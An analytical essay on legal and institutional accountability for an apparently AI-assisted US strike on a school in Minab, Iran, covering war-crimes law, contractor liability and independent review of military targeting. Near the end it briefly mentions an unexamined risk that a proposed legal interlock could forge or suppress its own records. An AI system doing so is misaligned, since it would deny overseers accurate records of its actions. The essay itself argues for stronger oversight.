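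Gary Corn, the former Joint Chiefs lawyer, told Lyngaas that the Minab inquiry would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI involved. The test is sensible, but more accurate software makes reliance more reasonable, which can leave nobody at fault for the errors that remain. If a program is right about 99 targets in 100, a commander who trusts it may be blameless for the ten wrong strikes that could result from a list of 1,000.

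Rona thinks the people who set the policies may be easier to prosecute than those who carried out the strike. Hegseth has denounced "stupid rules of engagement" and called for "maximum lethality". A prosecutor could quote him, but would have to show that such statements changed the rules or the staffing, and that those changes led to the strike on the school. The cuts to Central Command's civilian harm team are the most promising link between policy and the strike, though nobody knows whether a full team would have caught the error.

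### The UN mission's case for recklessness

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (UN Human Rights Council, 2026, A/HRC/63/61).

AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the missile was aimed at the school building, and had neither strayed nor narrowly missed the base next door. They found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes the report's list of murals, school signs and play areas that anyone could have found before the strike, along with satellite images that appear to show children in the courtyard. The mission held that the failure to update the targeting records and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that the United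 States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

According to The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*, the report also saw signs of the "deprioritisation" of civilian harm mitigation in American leaders' public statements dismissing their legal obligations.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what the planners knew from what they could have seen. A mural visible from the street shows that someone should have looked, which is the usual test for negligence. CNN's report that senior commanders approved old targets despite warnings would be better evidence of recklessness, because a commander who reads a warning knows there is some risk. A prosecutor would still need to show that the warnings covered the school's record and that the risk looked substantial.

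The risk of error can look small for a single target but large for the whole list. If one in 100 records on a list of 1,000 is wrong, each strike has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong place, but at least one strike will almost certainly do so. Courts normally judge attacks one at a time, so a commander could approve a list that almost certainly included a civilian site without taking a risk on any one target that a court would call substantial.

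It is also unclear who was aware of the risk. The mission attributed that awareness to "the United States", but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of it. The analyst who recorded the changes to the building in 2019 did not approve the strike, and the officers who did may not have known about the changes. The organization had enough information to avoid the attack, but possibly no single person had both the knowledge and the authority to stop it.

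Some lawyers who are very critical of the war have doubts about the report. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) objects to the mission's reasoning, though its writer is certain that the United States, Israel and Iran have all committed war crimes. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. In March, Rona had pointed out that lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker is indifferent to what it will hit, so a cruise missile aimed at one chosen building is an unusual example.

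### Is recklessness enough?

Even if the mission is right about what the Americans knew, whether recklessness can make an attack a war crime is disputed. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, sets out the case that it can. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a war crime must be committed "willfully", which it takes to mean intentionally or recklessly. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese argued in 1999 that a court could convict someone who shells a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully.

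But Galić's troops had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo for nearly two years, which is very different from one mistaken target on a long list. Other legal texts require more than recklessness. Additional Protocol I treats an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The US military usually takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, and its Law of War Manual states that poor military judgment does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions.

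In April, more than 100 US-based experts in international law stated that the strike had probably violated the law of war and could also be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible had been reckless. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), goes further. Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo considers the failure at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the planners had at least accepted the risk.

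That seems too strong on the public evidence. Planners who trusted the database may never have thought about the risk, which would be a serious failing but is different from knowingly taking it. More errors from the same file would strengthen Bo's argument. Kumar reports that satellite images also show a hit on the roof of a medical clinic in the compound, and clinics are protected too. If two protected buildings were on one small target list, that would look more like indifference than a single bad entry.

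The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information, and its response to the findings did not address the mission's reasoning. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report and said its own investigation was continuing. The White House said that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. President Trump said in June that nobody had hit the school on purpose, but the mission had not alleged intent.

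### Why nobody has to answer the finding

The mission investigates and reports but cannot charge anyone or order a government to pay. It interviewed 73 people and used a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below the proof required for a criminal conviction. Prosecutors elsewhere can use its evidence, but they need a court with jurisdiction.

The ICC does not have jurisdiction, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory without becoming a member. Doing so would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution for killing protesters, which the same UN report called a crime against humanity.

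American courts are the obvious alternative. Rona argues that the War Crimes Act covers a failure to take precautions, because it incorporates an article of the 1907 Hague rules that requires attackers to spare certain buildings "as far as possible". The article lists hospitals and buildings for religion, art, science and charity, but not schools. Rona thinks a school in an Islamic republic could qualify, but a defense lawyer would have a good reply, since American courts usually read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. Because the act allows the death penalty when a war crime kills someone, there is no time limit on prosecution, and a later administration could bring charges. Trump could prevent this by pardoning those involved before he leaves office.

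A pardon has no force abroad. Some countries can try foreigners for war crimes committed elsewhere, and Rona notes that Americans involved in the strike could face legal trouble if they traveled to one of them. But its government would have to be willing to arrest an ally's officers, and the evidence would still be classified in Washington.

### The people who built, approved and sold the software

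An engineer who trains a model badly is even further from the attack than the commander. To convict the engineer of helping to commit a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to show that someone committed one and that the engineer knew the work would assist it. A prosecutor is very unlikely to be able to show this about a careless engineer whose model fails three years later in a country nobody had tested it for. Officials who approve a system for service are easier to link to its use, because they sign a document saying what they checked, but a poor review is normally negligence rather than knowing assistance.

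Bo suggests looking at the people who set the software up. Bo says platforms of this kind let planners choose which data to use, and can flag old data and prompt a further check. In Bo's view, using outdated data without setting those functions properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The argument depends on whether Maven had a working check for the records used at Minab, and public accounts conflict on this. The argument would also establish a violation by the United States more readily than a crime by whoever chose the settings.

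Palantir's Pentagon contracts reportedly made the government mainly responsible for data quality, although some Central Command staff thought the software was checking the data for them. In a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, the contract terms would probably matter more than what users assumed.

The families in Minab never agreed to those terms, so they could try to sue Palantir for negligence or for selling a defective product. American law gives military contractors two strong defenses. The first comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any danger that it knew about and the government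 did not. This defense may be harder to use for software that changes every few weeks. It might also fail if a company knew officers were relying on a check its product did not perform and did not tell the government. There is no public evidence that Palantir did this.

The second defense comes from the US government's immunity for combat. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the United States and the makers of the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It held that in combat neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people targeted with authorized force, even by mistake. The protection is weaker if a contractor joins in abuses that the military did not authorize. In 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three men whom guards had tortured at Abu Ghraib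 prison in Iraq. Nobody has alleged anything like that about Maven, and a suit over Minab would be much more like the airliner case.

Regulators, lawsuits and the risk of losing customers give carmakers reasons to avoid mistakes. Developers of military AI face few such pressures, and Rona argues that this encourages them to err on the side of finding targets.

### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

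A person approved the target at Minab, so investigators have someone to question. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a truly autonomous weapon could leave nobody to blame. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. His example is a weapon that learns from experience and decides to kill soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming its programmers would be unfair because they could not predict the decision, especially if they had warned that the weapon might choose the wrong target. Blaming the commander would also be unfair because he sent the weapon into battle but did not control its choice. Blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts independently enough to escape control but is not mature enough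 to bear full blame, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

One reply is that the commander remains answerable for choosing to use the weapon. An officer who releases a guard dog into a crowd does not decide whom it bites, but we still blame the officer. A commander who knows that a drone often misidentifies tractors as tanks, and sends it over farmland at harvest time, recklessly risks the farmers' lives. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it would be unfair to blame commanders when the weapon's behavior is truly unpredictable. But using such a weapon is still a choice, and the law already forbids weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a military target.

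The reply works less well for a thoroughly tested weapon. If a drone makes one error in 10,000 attacks and the commander uses it only as approved, nobody has behaved badly when it kills a farmer. Defenders can point out that the same is true when a guided bomb's fin jams. That comparison is convincing only if one sees the drone's choice as a malfunction rather than as something closer to a soldier's decision. For the weapons that exist today, malfunction seems the better description. It would be harder to describe the choices of the learning, independent machine that Sparrow had in mind as malfunctions.

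Another reply is that the gap comes from weak enforcement rather than from machines. People chose the targets in Kunduz in 2015 and in Kabul in 2021, and no court tried anyone for either strike. If armies rarely prosecute when a person plainly made the decision, removing the person from the decision changes less than Sparrow's argument suggests. This describes the record fairly, but software could weaken enforcement further. Each person involved can say that someone else was responsible, as happened over Maven's data, and everyone who used the system can claim the "reasonable reliance" that Corn describes.

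### Making the state pay

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so a claim against the United States would require proof only that an American missile hit the school and that the attack broke international law, for example because the attackers had not taken feasible precautions. It would not require proof that any particular officer was guilty. Kumar notes that a state in breach owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and that an internal military inquiry cannot satisfy this duty.

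Iran would struggle to find a court that could hear a claim against the United States. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s and later ended the treaty with Iran that had allowed earlier cases. It could also veto any action by the UN Security Council. Iran sued under that treaty over the airliner that the Vincennes had shot down. In 1996 the United States settled the case and paid $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, without admitting legal responsibility.

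In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed requiring states to make such payments when autonomous weapons cause serious harm in violation of the law of war, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The proposal is modeled on the rule for dangerous work such as blasting rock, where a company pays for damage however careful it was. Crootof later extended the idea to civilian harm in war more generally, which would cover a strike like Minab, where a person approved the target. Governments accepted a similar rule for spacecraft in a 1972 convention, which requires the launching state to pay for damage that a falling satellite causes on the ground, without proof of fault.

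The main objection to Crootof's proposal is that states would have to agree to it, and those that bomb most have the least reason to do so. A major air campaign could also produce thousands of claims, whereas satellites rarely hit anyone. Another worry is that money would replace blame. At the rate of the 1996 settlement, 156 deaths would cost about $39 million, or very roughly $80 million in today's money, which is about the price of 40 Tomahawk missiles. A government striking 1,000 targets in a day could easily treat that sum as a running cost. However, the proposal would still allow criminal trials, and at present most families see neither a trial nor a payment.

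Even if no one had to prove fault, someone would still have to establish whose weapon it was. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for AI agents in general, strict liability is of little use without records that connect each action to a legally responsible person or organization. On the day of the Minab strike, a missile hit a sports center in the Iranian town of Lamerd. The UN mission found that 22 civilians died and identified the weapon as an American Precision Strike Missile. Central Command denies striking the town that day and says the missile in the footage looked more like an Iranian Hoveyzeh. Unless someone resolves that dispute, the families in Lamerd would have no claim against the United States even under Crootof's rule.

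## What would meaningful review require?

The families in Lamerd need someone to establish whose missile hit the sports center. In Minab the missile's origin is fairly clear, but it is still an open question how the school stayed on the target list and whether similar sites are still on it. A review must meet eight requirements to answer such questions and get the errors corrected. No military has shown publicly that it meets them all.

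### Evidence, and people who can use it

Investigators need records of the data, the model version, the output and what people did with it. Without these records, nobody can tell whether Maven showed no warning about the Minab school or someone dismissed one. Because software and databases keep changing, an army has to start saving them before a strike.

The investigators should be outside the chain of command, because otherwise the command can shelve sound findings for as long as it likes. The general who investigated the Minab strike came from outside Central Command, but Central Command made the appointment, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Investigators who answered to Congress or an independent agency would not owe their appointment to the command they were investigating.

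Investigators also need access to classified data and the supplier's code, or they will see only what the army and the company choose to show them. The army would have to include this right of access in the contract, since a supplier has little reason to grant it after a disaster. Investigators can learn little about how a machine-learning model behaves from its source code, so they would also need the trained model and a secure computer on which to rerun the original data. Some of a supplier's own staff may already have security clearances. The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir employs several former senior military officials, some of whom hold high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. Investigators should question such people but should not depend on them to explain their employer's product.

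The review must cover the whole linked system. An inquiry into only the launch crew or only the software would miss the gap at Minab between the tool that held the analyst's remark and the database that held the target entry.

### Checking strikes nobody complained about

Most reviews start with a complaint or a news report, so they miss strikes whose victims could not contact anyone. Soldiers' reports do not reliably fill this gap. During the air war against Islamic State, Dutch commanders filled in a form after each attack, which included a question about suspected civilian casualties. Only one of more than 500 forms from October 2014 to the end of 2016 recorded any, according to Ministerie van Defensie's *Nederlandse wapeninzet 2-3 juni 2015 Hawija, Irak* (2026), a letter from the Dutch defense minister to parliament. The answer was "no" on the form for a strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija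 that killed at least 70 civilians.

Reviewers can avoid this problem by also checking ordinary strikes, chosen at random. If 2 percent of approved targets are wrong, the chance that 149 randomly chosen targets are all correct is 0.98 to the 149th power, or 4.9 percent. Checking 149 therefore gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong target, and on average reviewers would find about three. A sample of 149 works about as well for 13,500 strikes as for 2,000.

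Even if reviewers find no errors in a sample, many of the strikes outside it could have been wrong. If all 149 targets turn out to be right, the reviewers can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 2 percent, but 2 percent of the 13,500 American strikes in the Iran war would be 270. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.2 percent, or 27 strikes, they would have to check about 1,500 targets.

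The calculation also assumes that the checker recognizes every wrong target in the sample.

| Share of wrong targets the checker recognizes | Chance that 149 checks reveal at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 149 |
| 50% | 78% | 299 |
| 20% | 45% | 748 |

A checker who reads only the file can easily miss that a target was wrong, and could approve the Minab strike for the same reasons that the planners did. The checker would read "naval facility", see an old photograph of a building inside a compound, and then watch video of the missile destroying that building. If the army had recorded everyone inside as a militant, the casualty report would also be consistent with a strike on the right target.

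Checkers, like the people who approve strikes, therefore need sources that the targeting staff did not use. After a strike, these can include residents' accounts. Adding some known mistakes to the sample without telling the checkers would show which row of the table applies.

### Stopping, correcting and making good

Reviewers need the power to suspend use, because otherwise the same fault can cause more wrong strikes while they write their report. They would rarely have to shut down a whole platform. After Minab, they could have barred strikes on fixed sites whose records nobody had compared with a recent image, except where the enemy was firing from the site.

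Corrections have to reach every database and every pending target. Someone must track where each record has gone, including target lists awaiting approval, and check the copies directly rather than rely on staff's assurance that they fixed them. Deleting a wrong entry may not be enough if developers also used it to train a model, because its effect on the model remains until they retrain it.

The last requirement is disclosure and redress for those harmed. Relatives who never hear of a review cannot supply the evidence it lacks, and in Kabul, footage from outside the military overturned the official account. A summary alone is only partial disclosure. Arab News reported that the Pentagon published a summary of its review of a 2019 strike in Syria, admitting faults in how the operation was handled but holding nobody accountable. Readers got the conclusions without the material they would need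 to dispute them. Redress usually means an acknowledgment and a payment, and need not wait for proof that someone was at fault.

### Civil aviation

Airlines fly millions of people a day with very few fatal accidents, partly because of how investigators treat mistakes. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board works separately from the regulator, and the law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use the facts its staff collect. Pilots can also report near misses and their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally won't penalize an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days.

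Much of this could work in the military. The US Air Force already holds two inquiries after a serious crash. One is a safety investigation that can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the other collects evidence for lawyers and relatives. Targeting staff could also report every target they removed at the last moment and why. The remark about the Minab school in 2019 was close to such a report, but nobody had the job of acting on it.

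Aviation also shows that too weak a response to a fault can lead to more deaths. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, American regulators warned pilots that a faulty sensor could push the plane's nose down, but they let airlines keep flying the model. A second crash less than five months later killed 157 people, and regulators around the world then grounded it.

Aviation's practice of separating fact-finding from blame would only partly work in war. Armies kill on purpose and sometimes deliberately kill the wrong people, whereas airlines do not intend to crash. States have a legal duty to prosecute grave war crimes, so confidentiality could cover an honest mistake but could not replace a criminal inquiry. Access is also harder, because aviation investigators can usually reach the wreckage, but a bombed building may be in a country that refuses to let investigators in. Ministerie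 van Defensie (2025) told parliament that Dutch law bars the country's Safety Board, which investigates accidents, from investigating any events in war.

### Intelligence oversight

Several democracies let outsiders with security clearances inspect their intelligence services' files. The Dutch oversight committee, CTIVD, examined the civilian intelligence service's wiretapping and signals interception every quarter, according to *Jaarverslag 2012*, its annual report for 2012–13. It also aimed to check, a year after each of its reports, whether the services had followed its advice, and said they had cooperated fully. The example is old, but both practices would suit targeting well, because inspectors would not have to wait for a complaint and would check whether anything had changed.

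Targeting reviews need to be quicker than wiretap reviews because inspectors can stop an improper wiretap but cannot undo a strike. A warrant request also contains most of what an inspector needs to judge it, whereas a target file is a less reliable guide because it may contain the mistake that led to the strike.

Giving reviewers security clearances also does not guarantee that any of them will object. A secret court and the congressional intelligence committees knew about the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records for years before a federal appeals court ruled it unlawful.

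The Pentagon has an inspector general who could take on this work. According to Truthout's opinion piece *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), a report by the inspector general in May raised new concerns about civilian harm mitigation. But the president can dismiss an inspector general, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025. An office meant to investigate unwelcome cases would need stronger protection against dismissal.

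### The Dutch commission on Hawija

On the night of June 2, 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija. Explosives stored there blew up and wrecked nearby homes. The official death toll is at least 70 civilians, but PAX, a Dutch peace organization, puts it at 85 or more. The public learned only in 2019 that the planes were Dutch. Parliament unanimously called for an inquiry in 2020, and a commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025.

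The commission examined the whole chain, from the American intelligence to Dutch staffing at the coalition's command center, and summarized its findings in an addendum a year later (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). Intelligence agencies had missed the quantity of explosives. Both the Dutch and American militaries should have known that people lived in the industrial zone, and the American commander knowingly took a risk. The Netherlands had neither an intelligence officer nor a lawyer at the command center to check the target. *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (Just Security, 2025) reports that the Dutch government accepted every recommendation and plans, before joining another coalition, to agree with allies on how they will report civilian casualties.

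The commission's weak point was its access to evidence. In a letter to the minister, it complained that it had spent a year and a half asking for video that a Dutch F-16 took the morning after the strike (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025). The ministry said someone had recorded over the video. Two months after the report came out, a newspaper quoted an official who found that implausible, and three days later the minister phoned Sorgdrager to say that the video had been found at an air base. The ministry had also given the commission only a filtered version of the mission archive.

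A separate inquiry found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden the video, and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and confusion over terms. Even an honest ministry can fail to produce evidence it holds, so investigators should be able to search its archives themselves. The commission also couldn't hear witnesses under oath, and the minister refused to arrange it.

Independent reviewers can also disagree about what they see. The commission concluded that officials who watched a compilation containing parts of the video on June 9, 2015, must have realized that civilian deaths were extremely likely. Three outsiders who investigated the Dutch detachment commander saw severe damage in the same video but no sign of casualties. They found that he had filled in his form honestly under the practice of the time, which was to report only what had been observed. He had phoned the ministry within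 hours of the strike to warn of possible civilian deaths.

Redress has come late, and only for the community as a whole. The government agreed to a €4 million scheme for the region while denying liability, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The minister then apologized in person in Hawija in January 2026. In June 2026 the government still refused to pay individuals, as De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports. The ministry says it cannot establish who suffered what. But journalists found an official compensation office in Kirkuk that assesses claims, and an Iraqi organization with data on more than 300 victims, according to Joop's *Yesilgöz' ministerie van Defensie weigert slachtoffers Nederlands bombardement Hawija te compenseren*. The ministry is right that causes are hard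 to prove after ten years, but it was responsible for much of that delay.

An American commission on Minab could make its inquiry as broad as this one, but visiting the site would be much harder because Iran is an enemy of the United States, whereas Iraq was an ally of the Dutch.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Some of the missing records could come from the targeting systems. In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would link each act of an AI system to a responsible person and to rules a computer can check. For defense uses, the military would first register the system, its model version and an accountable officer. Staff would then write the mission plan both as an ordinary order and as code. Before the system acted, a separate program called a legal interlock would compare the act with the plan and allow it, deny it or refer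 it to a named officer. The interlock would also record the decision, the version of the rules and a digital fingerprint of the data.

The design would most improve records and the power to suspend systems. A system could lose its permission to operate after an unauthorized update, which would tie the weapons review to the model actually in use. Withdrawing that permission would also stop every subordinate system that relied on it. For some kinds of attack, the plan could require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer.

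It would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab. A fingerprint proves that nobody has altered a file, and the old entry was out of date but unaltered. The interlock could have blocked the strike only if planners had written a rule against, for example, striking a fixed site without an image from the past year. If the plan had referred such cases to an officer, the commanders who reportedly overrode the earlier warnings could have approved this one too, although the record would have named them.

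*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that it has not yet analyzed threats such as the possibility that the interlock could forge or suppress its own records. It also has yet to report results from simulations comparing the harm done by AI agents with and without the system. Its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The commander and the legal officer still judge who is a civilian and what harm is excessive.

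Since July 2024 the Dutch ministry has had an office that helps outside commissions find documents, and it plans to build a database of its weapons use. It has also agreed to tell parliament within a week when it opens an internal inquiry into suspected civilian casualties. These measures need no new technology, and they address the failures that held up the Hawija inquiry.

### Secrecy, speed, cost, the enemy and candor

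Secrecy is the most serious objection to outside review, because a target file may identify an informant whom the enemy would kill. Investigators with clearances can read such a file and publish a version without the name, as intelligence overseers do. Other countries' secrets are harder to handle. The United States refused to share its full Hawija reports with the Dutch parliament and said only people with the right clearance could see them (Ministerie van Defensie). Allies would have to agree on access before they fought together. Reviewers would also need enough cleared staff. The volume of highly classified documents has strained the civilian-run commission on America's war in Afghanistan, according to Military Times' *Afghanistan war commission seeks better resources for daunting task* (2024).

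Commanders also worry about speed. Sampling takes place after a strike, so it causes no delay, but a suspension can cause delays, and a badly chosen one could lead to soldiers' deaths. That is a good reason to give each suspension an expiry date and an exception for self-defense, and to let a senior commander override it in writing.

Sampling costs little. If each of 149 checks takes four hours, five analysts can finish in about three weeks. Even at $200 an hour, the work would cost about $119,000, roughly 6 percent of the price of one Tomahawk missile. A full inquiry costs far more, and the one on Hawija took four years, so a military could conduct only a few.

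Published findings might help the enemy. If a report revealed that software misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, an opponent could buy that netting. Reviewers can instead publish how many civilian sites a military hit and keep the technical weaknesses secret, though outsiders would then have to trust them on part of the evidence. An enemy could also exploit a decision by reviewers to suspend strikes on every building marked as a school, by marking a barracks as one. A school sign should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatic protection.

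The objection about candor is that people stop writing down their doubts if a lawyer might read them later. An analyst who expected trouble might never have recorded the changes in Minab. Confidential reporting helps, but it can make a case harder to re-examine. The Hawija commission had promised to destroy its interview records four weeks after publication, which probably encouraged witnesses to talk. When it reopened the case, it had only its own analysis of what they had said. A sealed archive might have been better for both candor and later review.

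### The Minab response against the eight requirements

These scores are based on what officials had said publicly or told reporters by December 5, 2026, so the unreleased report could improve some of them.

| Requirement | Met? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Unclear | Images, interviews and the 2019 remark survive, but nobody has mentioned a recording of the Maven screens |
| Investigators outside the chain of command | Partly | The general came from elsewhere, but Central Command made the appointment |
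| Classified data and supplier code | Partly | The inquiry used classified material, with no word on Palantir's code |
| Whole linked system | Partly | It covered data, staffing, haste and software, but the standard intelligence review had not begun by July |
| Sampling ordinary strikes | No sign of it | No sample of the other strikes is public |
| Power to suspend use | No sign of it | The investigator is not known to have had this power |
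| Correction everywhere | Unclear | Palantir added new checks, but nobody has said whether staff corrected every copy of the entry |
| Disclosure and redress | No | The Pentagon has released no report, and no payment is public |

The lack of random sampling would be the easiest gap to close. The Pentagon could randomly select 149 of its 13,500 strikes for review now, without a new law or anyone else's permission.
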